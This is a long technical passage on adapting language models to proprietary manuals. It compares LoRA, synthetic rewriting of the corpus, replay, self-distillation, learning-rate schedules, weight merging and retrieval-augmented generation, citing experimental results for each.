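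That gain is only about six questions, and the larger Gemma 4 31B did slightly worse on the same test after its text training. Scores for short written answers were low, about 15 out of 127 for the Gemma 3 models, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model became a better adviser. But it does show that training attention adapters on raw manufacturing text does not have to cause a collapse.

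A team whose model collapses can test the adapter by setting its correction to zero, which restores the original model, or its compressed version under QLoRA. If the answers are still unclear, the problem is in the prompt, the software or the original model. If they recover, the team can increase the correction in steps, from 10% to full strength, to find where the answers get worse.

### Faults that LoRA cannot repair

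LoRA trains the model on the same text with the same loss. The adapter will still learn a misread torque value, and no choice of rank can recover a table that is missing from the text.

LoRA also doesn't supply the missing practice at answering questions. Freezing the original weights may slow the loss of existing answering behavior, but it can't teach that behavior to a base model. Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies that LoRA doesn't make facts much easier to retrieve either.

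In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, the form of the data mattered more than the training method. Llama-2-7B scored 0.263 on HumanEval after full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of raw code. With a rank-16 LoRA adapter, it scored 0.358 after four passes through 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, many written by GPT-4. Those examples were much more like the test problems than raw code was, and a team that trains on raw manuals doesn't get that benefit.

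## Does rewriting the corpus before training help?

LoRA changes how a model learns from a corpus, but a team can instead change the corpus itself by having a language model restate its manuals in many forms. In the experiments below, training on the restated text improves answers to closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights, much more than training on the raw text does. But the restated corpus is often hundreds of times larger than the original.

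A manual states most facts once or twice, in one wording. The experiments with invented people suggest that a model needs more than this to answer questions about those facts.

### One paragraph in several forms

Suppose that the P-40 manual contains this paragraph:

> Tighten the cover bolts of the P-40 pump to 85 N·m. Fit a new cover gasket every time you remove the cover. An old gasket lets air into the pump, which reduces its flow.

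A rewriter (the model that restates the text) could turn it into texts like these:

| Form | Possible text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The bolts that hold the P-40's cover need a torque of 85 N·m." |
| Question and answer | "Which bolts on the P-40 take 85 N·m? The cover bolts." |
| Summary | "To refit the P-40's cover, use a new gasket and tighten the bolts to 85 N·m." |
| Comparison | "A new cover gasket keeps air out of the P-40, while an old one lets it in." |
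| Link between two items | "If a P-40 delivers less after someone has had its cover off, an old gasket may be the reason." |

The question gives the torque before the bolts, so it trains the model on the fact in reverse. The last text connects removing the cover with low flow, although no sentence in the manual mentions both. Every text also names the P-40, but only one of the three original sentences does.

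A rewriter might also add that loose cover bolts let air in. That is plausible, but it would come from the rewriter's general knowledge, not the paragraph, and it could be wrong for this pump.

### Linking the items in a document

In an early version of this approach, Cheng, Huang and Wei used templates to build reading-comprehension exercises. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the exercises instead. They added the resulting 200 million instruction-response pairs, covering more than 40 kinds of task, to raw text. They report that continued pretraining on such text made Llama3-8B as good as or better than the much larger Llama3-70B.

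Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, worked with a much smaller corpus of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
2. GPT-4 receives the document again, together with two or three of those entities, and writes about how they relate to each other in it.

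A document with n entities has n(n−1)/2 pairs of entities, so 7 entities give 21 pairs and 30 give 435. Each pair makes the rewriter write about something different, whereas repeatedly asking for a paraphrase tends to produce similar texts.

The rewritten corpus came to 455 million tokens. Yang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on it for two epochs, with some general text mixed in, and tested the model on 4,609 four-option questions about the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the raw documents left accuracy below 39.5%, even though the researchers had tuned the number of epochs and the share of general text on separate questions. Adding more paraphrases helped little, and the researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

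The difference also showed in free-form writing. The researchers instruction-tuned the models, then asked them to summarise documents from the title and author alone. When asked for more detail, the model trained on raw text mainly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the important true claims and only a few more false ones.

Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the corpus added about the same number of points. To explain the shape of the curve, Yang and colleagues used a simple model in which a document states only some of the links between its entities. In each round, the rewriter picks two entities at random and follows the stated links from one to the other. It then writes out the link from the first entity to each one along the way. After t rounds, the share of links that the trained model knows is about:

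$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here p is the share of links in the original document, and C depends on how many more links follow from those. a_k is the chance that one round covers a given link, and μ(k) is the share of links with that chance. Seven entities form 42 ordered pairs, so a link that appears only when the rewriter picks its exact pair has a_k = 1/42. Such a link has a 64% chance of appearing within 42 rounds, 87% within 84 and 95% within 126, so each further batch of text adds less.

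The formula also implies that rewriting has a limit. Rewriting can spell out what a manual implies, but it can't supply a torque value that the manual omits. The curve the researchers fitted to their results levels off at about 64.5%, but only well beyond the amounts of text they tested.

### Study strategies and fixed prompts

Active Reading, described in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), uses a model to produce training text from each document. The model first proposes ways to study the document, such as making a timeline for a historical text or linking to related facts. It then applies each proposal to the document to write the training text.

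Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on raw documents and on several kinds of rewritten text, with about 4 billion words of each kind. The table gives the percentage of closed-book questions that each model answered correctly.

| Questions about | Original model | Raw text | Paraphrases | Questions and answers | Active Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 7.4 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 47.9 | 63.3 |
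| Financial reports, finding information | 3.9 | 18.4 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Financial reports, all questions | 6.0 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 26.8 |

Training on raw text improved the scores here, unlike in the EntiGraph experiment, but every kind of rewriting improved them more. The Wikipedia results may overstate the benefit of all the methods, because the original model had probably seen the articles in pretraining. Training could then have made facts the model had already learned easier to recall, which wouldn't help with unpublished manuals.

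The size of the corpus also matters. When Lin and colleagues added rewritten versions of 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in a much larger amount of general text. A team that tests rewriting on a few manuals therefore can't assume the same settings will work for its whole archive.

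*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model doesn't need to invent a strategy for each document. It used the same seven prompts for every text, asking for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. It compared methods at equal numbers of training tokens.

The original model scored 31.3% on 974 questions about 200 short Wikipedia passages. Training on rewritten passages raised the score to 91.3% with the seven prompts, 90.3% with Active Reading, 89.6% with questions and answers, and 86.9% with paraphrases. Such scores vary by about 0.9 points by chance, so the top three are hard to rank. Tang and colleagues don't include training on raw text in their main results, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from rewriting.

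Paraphrases did much better here than in the EntiGraph experiment. One likely reason is that the answers here were short phrases copied from the passages, while EntiGraph's questions about articles and books often required understanding the whole text. Torque values are more like these short answers, so a team whose users mostly look up values may not need a method more elaborate than paraphrasing.

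On the EntiGraph documents, with 455 million tokens for each method, the seven prompts reached 57.0%, questions and answers 52.3% and Active Reading 51.8%. Active Reading had clearly beaten questions and answers in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, but it did not do so here. Tang and colleagues examined five of the documents and found that many of the strategies the model had chosen barely helped or made it perform worse than before training. EntiGraph scored 56.2%, close to the best result, but it used a stronger rewriter.

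### Training on questions and answers alone

Training on generated questions and answers gives a model practice at the task its users will set. It can restore a weakened habit of answering and teach the model to recall a fact when asked about it. About 27 million tokens of question-answer pairs generated by GPT-4 were enough to raise accuracy on questions about the EntiGraph documents to 53.0%, which was higher than EntiGraph reached with a similar number of tokens.

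Yang and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning, but they trained on the question-answer pairs with the same procedure they used for EntiGraph, so the loss included the question as well as the answer.

If the generated questions leave out a fact, the model gets no practice recalling it. To test whether this explained the lower scores in their experiments, Lin and colleagues had a larger model check whether the generated texts contained the answers to 100 test questions. Questions and answers covered slightly more of them than the other methods did, and every method covered most of them once there was enough text. Accuracy still levelled off sooner with questions and answers than with Active Reading, so missing facts were not the main problem. The generated pairs resembled one another more than the Active Reading texts did, which may be why adding more of them helped less.

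Training on questions and answers also seems to help less with questions that need more than recall. On the full set of questions about financial reports, which includes calculation and logical reasoning, it did no better than training on paraphrases.

The gains don't always level off early. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on the EntiGraph documents, increasing the text from 27 million to 455 million tokens raised accuracy by 4.9 points with questions and answers and by 4.8 points with the seven prompts.

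A team can test the weakness by comparing the model's accuracy on facts that the generated questions cover with its accuracy on facts they miss. The team should also check that the model can still write longer answers.

### Does the knowledge come from the rewriter?

GPT-4 has far more knowledge than Llama 3 8B, so the smaller model could learn things from GPT-4's texts that aren't in the documents. Without seeing the documents, GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the EntiGraph questions correctly, compared with 56.2% for the trained model. The trained model must therefore have learned something from the documents, but these scores don't show how much of its gain came from GPT-4.

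A better control uses a weaker rewriter. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that extends the EntiGraph work, replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model in training. Accuracy was lower at every corpus size, but it rose at the same rate, and after 334 million tokens it still exceeded GPT-4's closed-book score.

Lin and colleagues found that both of their models scored higher when the rewriter was the same size as the model being trained. On the Wikipedia questions, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on text from an 8-billion-parameter rewriter and 62.3% with text from a 70-billion-parameter one. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% with text from the larger rewriter and 71.5% with text from the smaller one.

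*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) goes further by training the rewriter on only the same fixed set of documents, so the rewriter could not have added outside knowledge. A second model of equal size, trained on those documents and their rewrites, beat the best model trained on the documents alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. However, the study pretrained its models from scratch, and its scaling law predicts loss, not the quality of answers.

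Another control used invented facts, which no rewriter could know in advance, and rewriting still clearly helped. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies. The model correctly answered 6.8% of questions about them before training and 13.6% after training on the raw text. It reached 22.4% with nine times as much text from paraphrasing, and 24.5% with five times as much from EntiGraph. The exact gain is uncertain, because the paper also reports 27.4% for ten times as much paraphrased text, a large jump for so little extra text.

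Most of the benefit of rewriting doesn't seem to depend on the rewriter's own knowledge, but a better rewriter can add several points. When Tang and colleagues kept the method and the number of tokens the same, questions and answers from GPT-4 gave 53.0% accuracy and those from the cheaper gpt-oss-120b gave 47.5%. With the seven prompts, replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.5%.

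### Errors in the rewritten text

For the thesis, researchers checked 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph corpus by hand. They judged 53% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a story. The documents supported 94.4% of the remaining 70 or so (95% interval 88.9% to 98.6%). GPT-4 wrote these texts about stories and journalism, and Yang and colleagues warn that it might fabricate more when rewriting harder material, such as a research paper.

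Small rewriters can also lose the content. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives examples in which an untrained 1-billion-parameter rewriter produces generic advice or a summary instead of rewriting the text. In a pump manual, "tighten the bolts to 85 N·m" might become "tighten the bolts firmly". Training the rewriter with a reward for faithfulness kept its texts closer to the source.

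The experiments on noise suggest that scattered errors will do less harm than an error that appears in every version. If the scanning software has misread a torque of 85 as 35, the rewriter will repeat the wrong value hundreds of times in convincing prose, so a team should correct its source text first. A program can then flag every number in a rewritten text that doesn't occur on the source page. This won't catch a correct number attached to the wrong bolt, so someone still has to read a sample.

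### Text that resembles the test

Rewriting could also raise scores by producing the test questions or similar ones. Lin and colleagues tried a version of Active Reading that gave the rewriting model a description of the kind of test used. This raised accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 63.3% to 66.3% but lowered accuracy on finding information in financial reports from 66.2% to 61.5%. The ordinary version did nearly as well or better without that information, so preparing for the test can't explain most of the gain.

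EntiGraph's success at summaries is further evidence, because its prompts ask for text about links between entities, not for summaries or multiple-choice questions. According to the thesis, only 0.24% of eight-token sequences in the EntiGraph texts also appeared in the original documents. The rewriter therefore did more than copy, but this figure doesn't measure overlap with the test questions.

A team can control for this by writing its test questions before it sees any of the rewritten text. It can then search that text for close matches to the questions and report accuracy separately for the questions that have them.

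### The cost in tokens

The rewritten corpora were far larger than the originals:

| Experiment | Original tokens | Rewritten tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and books | 1.3 million | 455 million | 350 times |
| EntiGraph, lecture transcripts | 124,000 | 32 million | 260 times |
| Seven prompts, Wikipedia passages | About 30,000 | 120 million | 4,000 times |

The lectures came from technical courses such as data science, so they resemble manuals more than the stories do. Accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%, a much smaller gain than on the articles and books. Models trained on only a few million rewritten tokens often failed to give their answers in the required form, so a small amount of rewritten text doesn't reliably preserve a model's question-answering behavior.

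Expanding the company's 5 million tokens of manuals 350 times would produce 1.75 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues processed 6,090 tokens a second on eight H100 processors, so two epochs would take almost a week. The rewriter also has to read a document each time it writes about it, which made short outputs expensive. Generating 28 million tokens of questions and answers cost more than $5,000 at 2024 prices. Tang and colleagues put the price of gpt-oss-120b at about a fiftieth of GPT-4's.

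With the seven prompts, 27 million tokens raised accuracy on the EntiGraph documents by 13.0 points, and 455 million raised it by 17.8, so the first 6% of the text gave 73% of the gain. At that smaller ratio, the company would need about 105 million tokens, and training on them for two epochs would take about ten hours.

Pulivarthi and colleagues offer an alternative that takes less compute and needs no rewriter. During training, their method randomly replaces some of the input tokens, usually 15% to 30%, and still trains the model to predict the original next token. For example, the input might be "Tighten the irrigation bolts of the P-40 pump to" and the correct prediction "85". The replacements change every epoch, so the model can't rely on one exact sequence of words.

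On the fictitious companies, a version that uses a mask symbol instead of random words matched training on ten times as much paraphrased text, with about 15% of the computation. The loss on held-out questions and answers stayed stable with the replacements, whereas in ordinary training it rose sharply after reaching its lowest point within seven epochs. Combining replacement with paraphrases gave the best accuracy. The Korean experiment described earlier found little benefit from a similar technique, but it measured only how well the model predicted text.

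Pulivarthi and colleagues also tested two IBM technical manuals, the closest material here to a company's own documents. Ordinary training on the raw text raised accuracy from 25.6% to 29.7% on the first manual and from 11.8% to 14.6% on the second. Random replacement raised it to 43.5% and 20.8%, respectively. Even with this better method, the model answered more than half of the questions about each manual incorrectly.

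## What else preserves general ability during further training?

Rewriting a corpus helps a model learn from it, but the rewritten manuals still give the model no practice in unrelated skills such as algebra or French. To protect those skills, a team can mix general text into the training data (called replay), change the learning-rate schedule, or blend the trained weights with the original ones afterwards. Of these methods, replay has the most evidence.

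### Why a little general text goes a long way

If a share p of the training text is general, the training loss becomes:

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

At first the second term has almost no effect, because the gradient of the old loss is close to zero. Once the weights have moved, it resists further movement, most strongly in the steep directions. In the earlier example of two weights, the old loss has a curvature of 1 for the flat weight and 100 for the steep one. Suppose the loss on the manuals has a constant slope of 0.1 for both. With 1% general text, the steep weight stops after moving about 0.1, while the flat weight could move about 10. The model can therefore keep learning from the manuals by moving the flat weight. General text also contains words such as "sonnet", so training no longer pushes their output vectors away at every position.

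Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect in 1,500 runs. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on text from 12 fields, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, which is about the size of a company's document collection. They compared the models at the point where each predicted unseen text from the field best. Their rule of thumb is that 1% replay is enough to limit forgetting, and it hardly changed how well the models learned the new text. This formula fits their results:

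$$L_{\text{old, after}} = L_{\text{old, before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants for each field. With the constants for scientific papers and 5 million new tokens, the smallest model's loss on the old data rises by 0.42 without replay and by 0.15 with 1% replay. The largest model's loss rises by 0.09 without replay and by 0.07 with 1% replay.

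Replay can't remove the constant E, which is about 0.06 here. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to their learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining. Even training only on general text at that rate would undo some of the earlier progress.

The amount of general text can be small. In one run, a 1% share of general text came to only about 600,000 tokens by the best checkpoint. But if the pool is too small for a long run, the model trains on the same text many times and overfits to it as well.

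### Longer runs need more replay

One percent is probably too little for a large corpus. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), Thede, Chen and colleagues trained Nemotron and Qwen base models on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text. The table shows their results on legal text for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The last column gives the average fall in accuracy across four groups of multiple-choice tests.

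| Method | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Points lost on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.492 | 0 | 0 |
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Merging, 60% trained model | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| Merging, 80% trained model | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |

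Replacing a tenth of the legal text with general text prevented 77% of the rise in general loss without worsening the legal loss, but it prevented only 45% of the fall in test scores. A team that measures only loss, as Bethune and colleagues did, may overestimate how well replay protects its model.

Replay on Demand adjusts the amount of general text during training. It scores each candidate text x by how much worse the current model predicts it than a reference model does:

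$$\rho(x) = \text{loss}_{\text{current}}(x) - \text{loss}_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

For legal text, the reference is a copy that has already trained on the legal corpus, so the score measures how much the current model has left to learn. For general text, the reference is the original model, so the score measures how much the current model has forgotten. At each step, the method scores twice as many texts as it needs, half of them general, and trains on those with the highest scores. General text scores zero at the start because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet. By the end of the runs, general text made up 19% to 32% of each batch, and more of it came from the subjects the model was forgetting fastest.

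The results are good, but plain 20% replay did nearly as well, and Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once. Their method also requires a separate training run for the reference model, although that model can be smaller. A training step takes about three times as much computation as scoring the same text, so scoring adds roughly two-thirds to the computation of the main run. Most teams would do better to try a few fixed replay shares first.

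### When the original data are unavailable

A team that can't get a model's original pretraining data needs a substitute. For Qwen, Thede and colleagues used general text from Nemotron's pretraining data. When this text made up 17% of the training mixture, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 5.2 points on general tests after training on German, compared with 10.8 without replay. With Replay on Demand, it lost slightly more, 6.1 points, perhaps because the method's scores are less reliable when the general text comes from another model's training data.

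Another source of general text is the model itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a text. Although the model had been instruction-tuned, it produced text like its pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, a history of Cinderella and some Python code.

The study then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To limit forgetting, it added a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the replay text. If the original model gives each possible next token a probability pᵢ and the trained model gives it qᵢ, the penalty at that position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

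$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the original model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the trained model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.16. If it keeps the original probabilities, the penalty is zero. Training a model to match another model's probabilities is called distillation. This is a form of self-distillation, because the teacher is an earlier version of the same model.

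The KL penalty removed almost all the forgetting, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Replaying the OLMo text with the ordinary next-token loss instead caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because the ordinary loss trains the model to predict the substitute text, which moves it away from its original behavior, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions. Ordinary replay of substitute text doesn't always cause harm, though, since it worked well for Qwen.

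The study measured forgetting only with multiple-choice benchmarks, and text that resembles pretraining data gives little practice at conversation. A team training a chat model should therefore include general requests and responses in its replay data and test the model's written answers.

Self-distillation can also add knowledge. Context distillation trains a model without a document to match the outputs of a copy that has the document in its prompt. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that a model updated this way keeps the abilities it gained after pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty on changed predictions, which protected known facts while a model learned new ones, is another form of self-distillation.

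Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes pretraining models with 6 million parameters and then teaching them Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing its English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost some English with every gain in Spanish, even with the penalty. Llama-3-8B was pretrained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is between the two, so the experiment doesn't show how close Llama is to its capacity limit.

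### Replay can improve the new task

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that mixing in general text can help a model learn the new material, even though it takes up training time that could go to the manuals. The study trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens from a target field. With the best share of general text, the models predicted unseen instruction data as well as models trained without general text on 1.87 times as much instruction data. The multiple was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

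This may be because replay slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, and it may also keep the model from fitting the quirks of a small sample.

In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 200 million tokens of raw Basque text, and adding general text raised its accuracy on a Basque commonsense test by up to 2%. This experiment is closer to a company's situation than those with small models, but the gain is modest, and the test measures reasoning in Basque rather than recall of facts from the corpus.

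In these fine-tuning experiments, the researchers kept all the target text and added general text. A replay share of 20% therefore takes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many steps as training on the target text alone. For the company with 5 million tokens of manuals, that means 1.25 million general tokens per epoch, which is little extra training.

### Putting the domain text into pretraining

A developer that pretrains its own model can also include the domain text from the start. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* tested this in its small models by moving some of the target data to the earlier stage. For instruction data, replay alone helped as much as having 2.06 times the target text, and replay combined with the earlier start helped as much as having 4.80 times the target text. For code, moving target data earlier gave no further benefit.

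Larger experiments with chemistry texts, music notation and mathematical proofs gave similar results. In each field, 300 million tokens were mixed into pretraining as a few percent of the text, then used again for fine-tuning. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted unseen proofs better than a 3-billion-parameter model trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. In music, adding replay to fine-tuning didn't make up for leaving the music data out of pretraining. The smaller model costs more to train but less to run, and becomes cheaper overall after processing about a trillion tokens for users.

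Mixing domain text into pretraining is an option for model developers and for organisations with large private archives and the money to pretrain a model. A team that downloads a finished model can't change its pretraining. Five million tokens of domain text would also be too few. With 3 million tokens of music, a model overfitted even when the music made up only 1% of the text in the last tenth of pretraining.

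### Learning-rate schedules and the early dip

A team can always change its own learning-rate schedule, which usually starts with a warm-up that raises the rate over the first steps, followed by a gradual decay. According to *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024 that repeating the warm-up and decay while replaying old data could match full retraining, in a test that moved an English model to German. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* tried the schedule without replay on medical text and found little difference, with an average score of 37.7 compared with 37.4.

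The best peak learning rate depends on the model. In the same study, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama did best at 0.0003, but OpenLlama-3B got worse at that rate and did best at 0.00003. Replay makes higher rates safer, so it can shorten training.

Starting from a checkpoint saved before the original learning rate came down may help even more. In the 150-million-parameter models, using a single learning-rate schedule for pretraining and target text made the target data 2.8 to 9.9 times as effective as ordinary fine-tuning did. The researchers think this is because it avoided a second warmup and an optimizer reset. They ask developers to release these earlier checkpoints along with the optimizer's settings.

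A schedule also has to allow for the stability gap, the study's name for the early drop and recovery in medical scores described earlier. In OpenLlama-3B, the drop came within the first 5 billion tokens, and general commonsense scores followed a similar curve. The proposed explanation is that training pushes the model strongly towards the new text from the start, but starts pushing it to recover old abilities only after they have been damaged.

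The medical text came from the general web, so it may have contained enough ordinary prose to restore what the model had lost, but manuals might not contain enough. The company's nine epochs also amount to less than 1% of the text OpenLlama-3B had processed when the researchers first measured the dip, so the company's training could end before any recovery begins.

The study proposes three remedies:

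1. Train for several epochs on part of the corpus instead of once on all of it, so that the model has less new material to absorb at a time.
2. Choose the part that most resembles a trusted medical collection.
3. Keep the proportions of the original pretraining mixture, replacing only its web pages with medical text.

Together, they raised OpenLlama-3B's average medical score from 36.2 to 40.7 with 20 billion training tokens. A single pass through all 50 billion medical tokens raised it only to 37.4. Much of the gain came from one set of medical exam questions, where the score rose from 25.4, about the level of guessing, to 34.0.

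The remedies worked less well on Llama-3-8B, a stronger model. Its average medical score fell slightly, probably because the team didn't know its original mixture of training data and so couldn't replay it. After fine-tuning on each test's own questions, the treated model averaged 76.7, compared with 69.8 for the untreated one. Most of that gain came from the same exam set, where the treated model scored 81.4 and the untreated one 60.0. On another set of medical exam questions, the scores were 61.5 and 61.1.

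### Merging the trained model with its original

Merging happens after training and needs no data. The simplest version takes a weighted average of each weight in the original model, θ₀, and the trained model, θ₁:

$$\theta = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1$$

With t = 0.6, the result is 60% of the way to the trained model. At this setting, Thede and colleagues' legal model kept 92% of its improvement on legal text, and the drop in its general test scores shrank from 12.2 points to 3.0. This method preserved more than replay as measured by test scores, but its loss on general text remained much higher. The test scores are more relevant for a team that cares about answering questions.

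Many teams use spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. It treats each block of weights as a long vector and moves along an arc between the two versions:

$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0 + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1$$

Ω is the angle between the vectors. If both have length 1 and are 60° apart, their ordinary average has length 0.87, while the midpoint of the arc has length 1. At 5° apart, the ordinary average has length 0.999. So if training has changed the direction of the weights only slightly, the choice between the two methods matters little.

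In their first German study, Doll and colleagues used SLERP to merge three medical models with their instruction-tuned originals. The table gives average scores on medical exams, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

| Model | Original | After medical training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

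Merging preserved the gains from medical training and may have increased them slightly. Its effect on written answers was less consistent, as the earlier results for the two Mistral models showed. For Qwen, the AI judge preferred the merged model's answers to the original's in 66% of comparisons. Out of 216 answers, the number with typing errors fell from 118 to 41 for Qwen but rose from 85 to 125 for Mistral-7B. Both 7-billion-parameter models became wordier.

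Doll and colleagues say that merging restored the models' ability to follow instructions. But they compared written answers only from the original and merged models, not from the trained models before merging, so we can't tell how much ability the training removed or how much merging brought back. In later experiments with eight Qwen models, they again judged only merged versions. A team can make the missing comparison on its own model by testing several values of t, including 1, which is the trained model with no merging.

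### Comparing the costs and the evidence

A team can combine these measures, as the developers of AstroSage-70B did with replay and merging. The table compares what each measure demands.

| Measure | Data needed | Extra computation | Evidence for less forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replay | General text, from 1% of the mixture in short runs to 20% or more in long ones | About 25% more steps at a 20% share, if all the domain text stays in | Strong for loss and multiple-choice scores, weak for written answers |
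| Replay on Demand | A large pool of general text | A reference model, and about two-thirds more for scoring | Promising, from single runs in one study |
| KL penalty on the model's own text | None from outside | Generating the text and running the original model on it | Good in models with up to 1 billion parameters |
| Lower learning rate | None | More steps for the same learning | Good, from several studies |
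| The three remedies for the stability gap | A large domain corpus and the original mixture | Less than one pass through the full corpus in the main test | Mixed, with a slight fall in medical scores for Llama-3-8B |
| Merging | None, only the original weights | Almost none | Good on multiple-choice tests, mixed for written answers |
| Domain text in pretraining | Hundreds of millions of domain tokens | A full pretraining run | Good in models with up to 3 billion parameters |

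## When is it better to leave the weights alone and retrieve the documents?

If users mostly look up facts in manuals, retrieval is the better method to try first. Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, a program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this method as the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents that weren't in their training data.

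### From a question to a passage

A team prepares the documents once:

1. A program converts them to text and splits the text into chunks, often of a few hundred tokens. The chunks usually overlap, so that a sentence at the edge of one appears whole in the next.
2. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the language model, turns each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
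3. A database stores the vectors with their chunks.

For each question, the embedding model produces another vector, and the database finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. The program then puts those chunks and the question in a prompt, and the language model writes the answer. A common measure of closeness between a question vector q and a chunk vector d is:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

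Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the torque question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a chunk about tightening bolts with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96. A chunk about pump flow with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.80, so it ranks lower.

Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate chunk together. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) fetched 128 chunks for each question and kept the best eight. Some systems also search for matching words, which helps with codes such as "E17". Embeddings are better at matching "lid" in a user's question to "cover" in the manual.

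### Problems that retrieval avoids

Since no weights change, the model can't forget algebra, overfit to the manuals or lose its habit of answering. It doesn't have to recall the torque, because the manual's sentence is in the prompt. The order of the facts also matters much less. The Gemini model that failed reversed questions after fine-tuning answered nearly all of them when the facts were in its prompt. If the manufacturer changes a torque, the team replaces one page in the database. Users can also check the page themselves.

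Retrieval doesn't fix errors in the corpus, however. If the scanning software read 85 as 35, the model will probably repeat 35, and a search can't find a table that the software deleted.

### Retrieval compared with raw-text training

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, found that retrieval helped models answer questions about recent events much more than training on raw text did. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% of the questions correctly without either, 50.4% after training on raw text and 87.5% with retrieval. Raw-text training lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%.

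Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, found much the same with questions that required combining facts about events of 2024. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% originally, 32.0% after training on raw text and 65.4% with retrieval. Each question had four options, so the original model did little better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because the team used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of a common setting. It also favours retrieval, because each question came from a single 200-token passage, so one successful search could supply all the facts.

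Supervised training on questions scored highest in that study, at 81.3%. But one language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same passages, so many of the tested facts had probably appeared in training. The trained model also chose an option through a classification layer and couldn't write an answer.

In the manufacturing study by Sagor and colleagues, experts judged the retrieval system's answers more accurate than the original model's in 75.5% of comparisons and more relevant in 90.8%. They judged the fine-tuned model's answers more accurate than the original's in 5.6%. The experts didn't compare the retrieval system with the fine-tuned model directly, so the gap between 75.5% and 5.6% doesn't measure how much better retrieval was.

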